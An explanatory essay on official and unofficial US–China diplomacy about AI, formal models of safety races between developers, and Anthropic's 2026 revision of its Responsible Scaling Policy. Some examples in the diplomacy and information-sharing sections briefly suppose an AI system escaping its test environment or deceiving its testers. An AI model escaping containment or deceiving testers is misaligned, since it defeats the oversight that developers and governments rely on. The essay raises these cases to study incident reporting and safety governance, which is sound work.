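# Official, semi-official and unofficial diplomacy on AI, and whether it can prevent a race to the bottom in safety

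## The three tracks of diplomacy

People who study international relations call diplomacy between governments Track I. Ministers and diplomats meet, negotiate and sometimes sign agreements. In Track II, academics, retired generals, company researchers and former ministers from rival countries discuss the same problems, sometimes for years, without any authority to settle them. When serving officials join such a meeting and speak for themselves rather than for their ministries, it is usually called Track 1.5. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now discussed on all three tracks, including between the United States and China, which are among the leaders in building powerful systems and have a badly strained relationship.

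Four questions separate the tracks: who attends, in what capacity they speak, whether they can commit a state, and what becomes public.

| | Track I | Track 1.5 | Track II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Ministers, diplomats, other officials | Serving officials and outside experts | Academics, former officials, company staff, leaders of private organisations |
| In what capacity | As representatives, under instructions | Officials speak personally, experts for themselves | Everyone speaks personally |
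| Can they commit a state? | Yes, within their instructions | No | No |
| What becomes public | Official positions and joint statements; the bargaining often stays private | Usually little | Sometimes a summary or a joint statement, rarely who said what |

Which track a person is on depends more on the capacity in which they speak than on the job they hold. A private citizen can work on Track I if a government appoints him, and *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a handbook from the United States Institute of Peace, gives former president Jimmy Carter as an example. A government's approval can also change within a year. Joseph Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that Carter's 1994 trip to North Korea reportedly annoyed President Clinton, but that Carter went to Haiti later that year with Clinton's approval.

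A secret meeting can still be official. In Canadian Government Executive, Peter Jones, a scholar and former official who runs Track II dialogues, distinguishes them from "backchannel" diplomacy, in which governments send people under instructions to talk quietly and at arm's length. A backchannel is therefore a secret form of Track I. Jones thinks mistaking a Track II meeting for a backchannel does harm, because it leads outsiders to suspect secret deals.

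Writers disagree about whether Track II can include serving officials. USIP excludes them and assigns every mixed meeting to Track 1.5. *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia* includes in Track II dialogues that non-state bodies organise and officials attend in an "unofficial" capacity, so the same meeting could carry either label. On AI, Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, and Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, use roughly the same definition as USIP. That definition is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a serving official took part.

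Unofficial dialogues commonly run under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule is meant to let people try out ideas without being publicly identified with them. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to consider keeping the list of participants confidential too. They accept that this may reduce a dialogue's credibility, and suggest announcing only some of the names as a compromise. Confidentiality also makes it harder to find out later what the talks achieved, because the public record may contain nothing to connect an idea raised in a closed meeting with a government policy that includes it.

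### Where the terms came from

The practice existed before it had its name. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar and former senior Australian diplomat, looked for a way to deal with deep conflicts without one side overpowering the other. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, Burton wanted participants to uncover the underlying causes of a dispute together through dialogue. He thought it useless to invite officials because they would come to defend positions.

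The terms "Track One" and "Track Two" diplomacy date from 1980. The Carter administration had halted cultural and educational exchanges with the Soviet Union after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Some forty people met for a week in 1980 at the Esalen Institute in California to discuss relations between the two countries. Montville, then a Middle East specialist at the State Department, told the others that he did Track One diplomacy and they were doing Track Two. The phrase reached print in the winter of 1981–82, in an article that Montville wrote with Davidson, a psychiatrist, for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The article, *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), argued that Americans and Russians could talk constructively on several levels, about matters as hard as strategic arms limitation and covert action.

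Psychiatry influenced the fuller definition of Track II that Montville later wrote for a State Department book. He defined it as unofficial, informal contact between members of adversary groups or nations, who try to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise resources in ways that might help resolve their conflict. He argued that it is needed because leaders have to look "strong, wary, and indomitable in the face of the enemy", which makes it hard for them to explore a compromise in public. People who hold no office can explore one because nobody requires them to bargain for advantage. Montville insisted that Track II assists official diplomacy and does not replace it.

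Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, accepts the idea of Track II but regrets the word "diplomacy", which properly belongs to people who represent a state. He also doubts that any single definition can cover the field. Some writers define Track II by what happens at a typical meeting, but no two processes are the same. Others define it by who attends, but attendance runs from people wholly outside official life to officials "acting in their private capacity". Still others treat it as a preliminary to negotiation, but it can also run alongside official talks or aim at an alternative to them. Jones adds a variety that aims at the security of a region rather than the resolution of a particular conflict. Talks about AI seem closer to that variety than to Montville's original. The United States and China have many disputes, but they both face the technical problem of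 keeping an advanced AI system under control, and changing how they feel about each other would not solve it.

In Canadian Government Executive, Jones lists common traits instead of giving a strict definition. The meetings are small, informal and recurring, often with an impartial "third party" in the chair. Participants step back from official positions and look for the causes of the dispute, and organisers expect them to have some influence at home. That last trait creates what practitioners call the autonomy dilemma. People close to government can get new ideas heard there, but they are less likely to have them. A more independent group may think more freely, but officials may not know or trust its members.

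Officials have often wished that unofficial, or Track II, talks would not happen. In the foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz admits that he was wary of them as US secretary of state, and that more than once he had his department tell a foreign government that Washington was not involved in an initiative and did not endorse it. After leaving office, he took part in such talks and came to value them for exploring ways forward "without committing anyone to anything". Both reactions come from the fact that unofficial talks bind nobody, which lets participants say more than diplomats can but also means that the other side cannot rely on what they say.

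### One topic on three tracks

To see the difference, suppose that the United States and China each want to hear about dangerous AI events in the other country, but have no shared definition of an "AI incident". Without one, it is unclear whether either government should expect to hear about a system that escapes its test environment but that engineers stop within an hour, or a military system that picks the wrong target during an exercise without hurting anyone.

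A Track II group could begin before the governments agree on an agenda. A dozen researchers, retired officers and former diplomats might meet three times in a year, work through twenty hypothetical cases and agree on fifteen. The other five would show which kinds of case divide them, such as near misses or anything military. The group could publish a draft definition under its members' own names, but it could not say whether either government would accept the draft, and it could not require any company to report anything.

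If two serving officials from each side join the meeting, it becomes Track 1.5. Jennifer Staats of USIP describes such meetings as a place to get reactions to "trial balloon" ideas before they enter the official process. An official who says, speaking only for herself, that her ministry would never accept a definition covering military systems may save the group a year of work. She can take the draft back to her office, but she cannot promise that her ministry will accept it, and her foreign counterparts have no right to hold her to anything she said at the meeting.

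On Track I, the two governments could adopt the definition, publish it, and name the offices that would exchange notices under it. But officials on this track can't easily explore ideas together, because any wording a delegation proposes counts as its government's position, and the other delegation will ask what lies behind it. A delegation also has limited power at home. It can promise that its government will report incidents, but if a private company holds the information, the government may need a law to make the company disclose it.

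A definition adopted by both governments would be a modest confidence-building measure. Such measures are limited steps, such as advance notice of a military exercise, that make each side less likely to misread the other. If Beijing does not report an event that Washington considers serious, Washington may suspect concealment when the two governments have simply set different thresholds. A shared definition would prevent that mistake, but it would not restrict what anyone may build or stop a government from hiding an incident. Guest and Williams note that governments might also deliberately tell each other about the level of their AI capabilities as part of a confidence-building measure.

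There is some reason to think the invented topic is realistic. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about informal diplomacy on AI for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They concluded that near-term cooperation is most feasible in less technically sensitive areas, such as incident reporting and shared classifications of risk. This conclusion is based on what experts expect, and no one has tested it by asking a government.

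### Why the lines blur

The four questions work less well between the United States and China, because "official" and "private" mean different things in the two countries. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to government, on average, than their American counterparts, because the Chinese state probably has more political influence over universities and companies. Their main example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of advanced models in 2023, which they describe as a quasi-government organisation that receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing. A researcher from such a body may have to consider what the government would like to hear, even without holding a government post.

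Unofficial talks can still be useful when one side's participants are closer to their government than the other's. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together during the Cold War, had the same imbalance. A foreign listener may learn more about official thinking from a Chinese academic than from an American one, because the Chinese academic is closer to decision-makers, but may learn less about what the academic personally believes. The listener often cannot tell whether a remark reflects official thinking or the speaker's own view. However, an organiser who excluded everyone with ties to the state would lose the participants most able to take ideas back to their governments.

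American participants blur the line in a different way, because many are former officials. Organisers invite them because people in government still listen to them. Shultz notes that at the India–Pakistan nuclear meetings that Jones ran, retired participants from both countries had held very senior posts "just a short time before". Former officials can no longer commit the state, but a foreign counterpart might reasonably wonder whether somebody in Washington had approved the message. The value of their contacts presumably depends on who is in office, and someone with access to the White House may lose it when the administration changes.

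The firms that build the most capable AI systems know things about them that governments do not, including what happened in internal tests. This complicates diplomacy on AI much more than it did Cold War arms control. Xu and Sun complained in 2024 that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or people from industry. Including more company staff would make these dialogues better informed, but Guest and Williams point out that a developer may not want its employees to attend, in case they reveal what it has achieved. Trust in companies is also low. Experts surveyed by Ebner and colleagues ranked companies lowest of all the actors on qualities relevant to governance, despite the companies' technical knowledge.

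Company executives also fit awkwardly into the table above. An executive at a Track II meeting cannot commit the United States to anything, but if she runs her company, she can commit it. The company's decision about how carefully to test a new model before release may matter more than any agreement a diplomat could sign that year.

### The claim about safety

Supporters of these channels hope that talks can not only improve relations between rivals but also stop them from undercutting one another on safety. A safety standard, meaning any test, limit or safeguard that a law requires or a developer adopts, takes time or money, or reduces capability. A developer that expects its rivals to skip a standard has a reason to skip it too. If every competitor reasons this way, standards fall, perhaps to a level that none of them would have chosen. This is the race to the bottom, and it can happen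 between states as well as companies. Guest and colleagues suggest that a published summary of a dialogue could show that American and Chinese experts worry about the same risks. They say this might help to prevent actors in both countries from leaving out safety measures because neither side expects the other to reciprocate.

The reasoning is plausible but has a gap. Learning that Chinese scientists are worried does not show that Chinese developers will accept a delay, and the same holds in the other direction. Track II participants can convey scientists' concerns, but only people who control a company or a government can say whether it will accept a delay, and even then a rival may want some way to check. Dialogues can also do harm. Guest and Williams warn that they may spread technical know-how, which could narrow the gap between competitors and tempt them to cut corners. Formal models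 of such races give conflicting results on whether knowing more about a rival's capabilities makes things better or worse. Sharing information with allies should meet fewer of these obstacles, since allies have less to fear from each other, but it leaves out the rival whose progress creates the pressure.

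## How competition can lower safety, and what information does to it

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest account of a race to the bottom. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this game to countries competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Defecting here means refusing to pause, and both countries end up at the lowest workable level of safety. The game explains why safety falls, but not what would make it fall less. Explaining that requires a model in which competitors choose how much safety to give up, and in which the amount they know about each other can vary.

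*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents such a model, which later writers have extended or disputed. Surprisingly, developers in the model may take more risks when they know more about one another. If that held generally, some talks meant to slow a race could make it worse.

### A race in which safety costs speed

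In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. No other team finishes, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

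Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing a safety level of only 0.2, for a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 80% instead of 50%.

The upper limit on teams' capabilities, μ, determines how far skill can outweigh recklessness. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. That will rarely change who wins if μ is 10, but it nearly always can if μ is 0.1.

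A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as somebody builds it safely. When e is 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out stronger enmity, in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

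They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its precautions a little because the others have just done so.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what people and money they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. The assumption fits today's companies poorly because they constantly test their models, but it provides a baseline.

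All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of εse/μ. It also has a cost. In the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when se/μ = 1/n. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium is

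s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety and the risk disappears. Adding teams lowers safety because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Now let two teams know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The laggard can still win, but only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can therefore win with safety of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Undercutting pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as saying that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety low enough that the laggard has nothing to gain, so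 it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (enmity e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3. If enmity were 0.5, it would choose 0.6.

The comparison with the baseline requires averaging over all the gaps that chance might produce. With μ = 1, the average gap between two teams is one third. At e = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap, so average safety is also one third and the average risk of disaster is about 67%, up from 50% when the teams had no information. At e = 0.5 the average risk is about 42%, up from zero.

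Safety falls most when a team knows that its rival is close behind. If a team knows nothing about its opponent, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning. If it knows that its rival is just behind, it also knows that a small cut by the rival would decide the race. With a gap of 0.05 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95%. With a gap of 0.9, the chance is only 10%, but such gaps are rare. Two teams drawn at random are within 0.25 of each other about 44% of the time.

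### Knowing oneself and knowing the rival

The jump from 50% to 67% mixes two changes, because the teams learn about themselves as well as about each other. Armstrong and colleagues also work out a case in between, in which each team knows its own capability and no one else's. A team with capability x then chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is higher than 1. Weak teams cut the most, because they expect to be behind. For two teams, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

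| μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In the top row, all the added risk comes from teams learning about themselves. Learning about the rival makes the race safer in the next row and more dangerous in the last two, where capability counts for more. At e = 0.5, the effect changes from safer to more dangerous when μ is about 1.7. *Racing to the Precipice* claims in its abstract that danger rises the more teams know about one another. That is too strong, and the paper acknowledges the exceptions in its body.

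Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by asking when a careless team wins. If each team knows only its own capability, a careless winner must be weak, so all the other teams must be weak too. This quickly becomes unlikely as μ rises. If teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is careless whenever the runner-up is close in capability, which can easily happen even when both are strong.

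The comparison between the last two columns matters most for diplomacy, because a developer already knows a good deal about its own models and governments cannot take that knowledge away. Telling it about a rival therefore has a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest, and can either raise or lower safety.

### When disclosure helps

In the model above, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Research rarely works like that. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) keep most of the model but add luck. The team with the higher score is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If one team's score is 0.2 higher after the deduction for safety, it wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 88% of the time when m is 10.

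Disclosure now makes the laggard stop taking risks if states learn that they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger when decisiveness is low, so publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, publishing makes it more dangerous. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

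The reason is that luck gives states less reason to cut corners on safety when they know their rival's capability is close to their own. As m falls from a high level, a lead no longer guarantees victory, and both states quickly become more careful. Secrecy slows this adjustment, because states that fear they are weak go on taking risks. In a race with no luck at all, secrecy makes no difference, at least in this example. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues describe such a race, and for the same μ and enmity they give a risk of about 49% whether or not the rival's capability is known.

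Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the finish, once scientists know what works. If they are right, the same announcement could ease a race at the start and intensify it near the end. Nobody has measured m for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the race is over. Beliefs about m also matter, because a government that wrongly thinks success is near and certain will act as if the race were decisive. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against giving in to hype.

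Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a race can be more dangerous when one state lags behind than when the two are close. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with what it already has, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, a tie is more dangerous.

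The two models disagree partly because Armstrong's teams make a single choice, without the option of waiting to learn more. Stafford and colleagues also assume that each state always sees how much the other knows, so they do not compare openness with secrecy. Even so, their result suggests that a hostile state may become reckless if disclosure reveals that it is behind but still has a chance. Lower enmity never raises the risk in any of the three models, and no other variable has such a consistent effect.

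### Four kinds of information

All of this concerns news about who is ahead. Governments and companies can also share safety methods, test results and incident reports, which affect a race differently.

| Kind of information | Example | What it changes | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability information | How well a new model writes software without help | What competitors know about the gap | It may reveal a close rival, or help a weak one catch up |
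| Safety techniques | A method for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers | What a given level of safety costs | It may encourage competitors to deploy riskier systems |
| Test results | A finding that users can easily get past a safeguard | What developers believe about the danger | The same result may reveal capability |
| Incident reports | Notice that a system escaped from its test environment | What developers believe about the danger | The report may embarrass its author or reveal capability |

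*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) discusses whether AI safety resembles a public good, which is available to everybody and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Safety techniques fit this description well, because a developer that gives one away can still use it. Information about capability can also be shared without being used up, but a developer's lead loses its value when a rival catches up.

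The Armstrong model can be extended to techniques that let a team add safety with less loss of performance, although the paper does not do this. If each unit of safety takes k units off a team's score instead of one, the same reasoning as before gives s = μ/(nke) when no team knows any capability, and s = Δ/(ke) when there are two teams and each knows both capabilities, with an upper limit of 1 in each case. Halving k has the same effect on s as halving enmity, e. With e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lets a leader that is 0.3 ahead raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Averaged over all gaps, with μ = 1, the risk falls from 67% to 42%.

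Stafford and colleagues warn that when a powerful technology becomes safer, states may deploy it where they would previously have held back. They call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a cautious version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the cautious version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can build. A technique that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely.

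The danger that a safety improvement will increase overall risk is greatest when the improvement is small and states would otherwise hold back from deploying the technology. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying everything they have, so making it safer reduces the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make a powerful technology much safer. That advice is hard to follow because researchers would have to predict how a foreign government will react to an improvement nobody has yet made.

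The Armstrong model leaves out one way that test results and incident reports can help. It assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, but real developers may underestimate the danger. Suppose two teams, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of any capability, both believe the chance of disaster is a fifth lower than it is. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the real risk rises from 50% to 75%. The rise is this large because each team underestimates how much caution reduces the risk and also overestimates the chance that winning will end safely. A credible accident report could correct the error for everyone at once, without revealing which team is ahead.

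In practice, these kinds of information overlap. If a testing body finds that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, it has learned about both the model's safety and its capability. A government could share the test method and the fact that a safeguard failed while withholding the model's full scores, but a competent rival might still infer a good deal about the model's capability. Stafford and colleagues point to a related danger, that greater openness could turn a laggard with no chance of winning into a serious competitor.

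### What sharing among allies could change

None of these models includes an alliance whose members share information with each other but not with a rival. Applying the formulas to such an alliance is therefore an interpretation, and its conclusions have less support than the papers' own results.

Close cooperation could reduce the number of separate competitors. With μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, going from three teams to two raises safety from 1/3 to 1/2. This only works if the teams that join forces stop racing each other. Two companies that share safety methods but still compete for customers are still two teams. The gain also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, having more teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak and desperate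 team.

Lower enmity is a more promising effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations and groups could reduce it by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Low enmity also explains why allies can tell each other more. If two teams are only 0.1 apart, a leader facing a bitter rival chooses safety of 0.1. If their enmity is also 0.1, the leader can choose total safety, because the laggard loses little by letting a friend win. But an alliance between governments does not guarantee low enmity between companies. Two firms in the same city may care more about beating each other than two allied governments do.

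Sharing within an alliance also changes its position against outsiders. If the alliance is already ahead and pooling its work doubles its lead over a bitter rival from 0.2 to 0.4, it can double its safety. If the alliance is behind, pooling may narrow the gap and push the leader to reduce its safety. Pooling also helps only if a leading alliance uses its lead to be safer, which is a political choice that the equilibrium simply assumes.

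### If the winner does not take everything

All the figures so far are based on a race with one winner and one prize. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that at most one country could win a race to AGI or beyond, and that it might not be the United States. They also report the contrary view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If a rival could copy the winning system within months, losing would matter much less, and e should be lower.

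*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the size of the winner's advantage is a variable, W. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. Pausing is completely safe, and racing has a safety level of 0.85. If a disaster is worth 0, even a country certain to win by racing can expect no more than 0.85. When W is below 0.15, losing safely is worth more than that, so racing against a country that has paused makes no sense. The paper's hopeful subtitle suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This depends on how large they believe the winner's advantage is, and a government that believes the winner will dominate the world will put W close to 1.

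When the prize is large and nearly all of it goes to the winner, firms may fear coming second more than losing money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. Dividing the prize reduces the incentive to be first, and liability for unsafe deployment makes carelessness more expensive. Governments can use both remedies without knowing which firm is ahead.

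The Armstrong model includes shared losses, since a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so each team already has some reason to hope that its rivals are careful. It leaves out accidents during the race, including those that losing teams cause. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their version of the model so that the loser's precautions count too. Each state then keeps less of the benefit of its own caution, and safety falls. With enmity of 0.9, no knowledge of capability and equal weight on both states' precautions, safety is 55% of what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it was already at its upper limit.

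They also allow for some states being less concerned about a disaster than others, and suggest that autocracies may be among them. In the model, a democracy then chooses less safety when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy. The assumption about autocracies is debatable, but the same effect would occur with any competitor that believed it could escape the consequences of an accident.

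A race to the bottom can happen even if a careless developer's disaster does not harm its competitors. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study a race over many rounds in which careless developers move faster, but a developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings. Developers that finish together divide the prize. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large, private and common interests conflict whenever the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, everyone would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads as developers copy whoever is doing best. When the risk is higher, developers become careful without any help. When it is lower, carelessness is better even for the group, although Han and colleagues do not count harm to bystanders.

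The problem also changes when firms can adjust their speed over time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms would do so. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Once the more advanced firm's AI has moved beyond what existing safety work can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that are equally advanced can both pause while they are not too far past that point, but they race once they are further beyond it. Faster progress on safety makes pausing more likely, but both firms may still race because each expects the other to, even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can.

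### Promises that nobody can check

The teams in Armstrong's model cannot make agreements. Two teams with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of any capability each expect a payoff of 0.25, since each wins half the time and half of the wins end in disaster. If both kept a promise of total safety, each would expect 0.5. But either could cheat by lowering its safety to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.54 and reduce the honest team's to 0.33. Because the cheat gains only about 0.04 while the honest team loses about 0.17, fear of being cheated is a bigger obstacle to agreement in this example than the temptation to cheat.

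*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that favour cooperation between developers. Three of them hold in the example: both sides gain a lot from joint care ("shared upside"), both lose a lot from joint carelessness ("shared downside"), and neither gains much by cheating a careful partner ("low advantage"). The fourth, "low exposure", is missing, because a careful developer loses a lot if its partner cheats. Cooperation therefore depends on the fifth, "high trust", which is each side's confidence that the other will keep its word.

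Some of these conditions depend on beliefs that talking can change. Askell and colleagues want to correct the belief that developers can safely ignore the risks, and to correct overestimates of how much competitors' interests conflict. They think this may matter especially between countries with different languages and cultures. Unofficial dialogues seem well suited to this, since an expert can explain a risk without having authority over a government. But a developer that has promised to be careful also needs to know whether its partner is keeping the same promise.

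OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same paper, recommends communication about risks and benefits, technical collaboration, incentives to meet standards, and greater transparency. The race models suggest that it matters what developers disclose. An inspector could confirm that a company had run agreed tests and kept its safeguards on without revealing how capable its newest model was. That would reduce rivals' fear of being cheated without showing them how close the race was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often unreliable, so even an honest announcement about capability might mislead.

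Sharing can also be a reward for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. A leader in AI would share some of its discoveries, and a laggard would agree not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. Stafford and Trager find that this bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Cash works less well because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement.

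The bargain is possible only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. If the everyday benefits of AI are modest, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits and the prize for winning are both large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal, but sometimes must not be too close. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, though they expect a laggard's withdrawal to ease the pressure to cut that spending.

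Han and colleagues test a simpler version, in which careful developers speed up other careful developers, for example by exchanging knowledge or staff, but slow themselves somewhat by doing so. They find several situations in which this keeps development safe and makes it faster. Punishing careless developers can also work, but in some conditions it slows innovation that would have done more good than harm. Copying a competitor's last move, careful or careless, does not help in their model, because a developer that was careless from the start may win the prize before retaliation has done it much harm.

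## Whether safety standards have fallen under competition

The race models explain how competition could lower safety, but not whether it has. Two claims need testing: that AI companies undercut one another on safety, and that governments do. Evidence for one claim does not establish the other, because a company can tighten its own rules while its government repeals laws.

Convincing evidence that competition has lowered safety standards would show that someone weakened a standard and cited a competitor as the reason, and that no other explanation fits better. The stated reason may not be the real one, since a company that finds a safeguard expensive may prefer to blame its rivals, and a politician who dislikes regulation may use China as an excuse. This test would also miss some cases, because a race can do damage without anyone weakening a standard. A developer might rush its tests or never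 adopt a safeguard it would have adopted without rivals, and outsiders would struggle to notice either.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules it first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

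Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that pledge. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

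In this case, a developer weakened a standard and named its competitors as the reason. It is harder to tell whether there is a better explanation. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was reacting to carelessness that it expected from rivals but had not yet seen. That fits the race models, in which teams cut safety because of what they expect others to do. But when it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it might have needed were beyond any single company. A RAND report on protecting models from theft describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

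Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the pledge had never been unconditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also find that the 2026 version lowers none of the safeguards already in use. Anthropic instead dropped promises about future models, including one to protect them against theft by foreign states. That protection is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

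Williams and Freund see it as an important change that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. An appendix commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it can match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition is met, and the promise has no effect if rivals reveal nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

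Expected competition therefore helped to weaken Anthropic's promises about future action, while the protections on its existing models stayed in place. But Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause less alarm. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own, which would start a race to the bottom.

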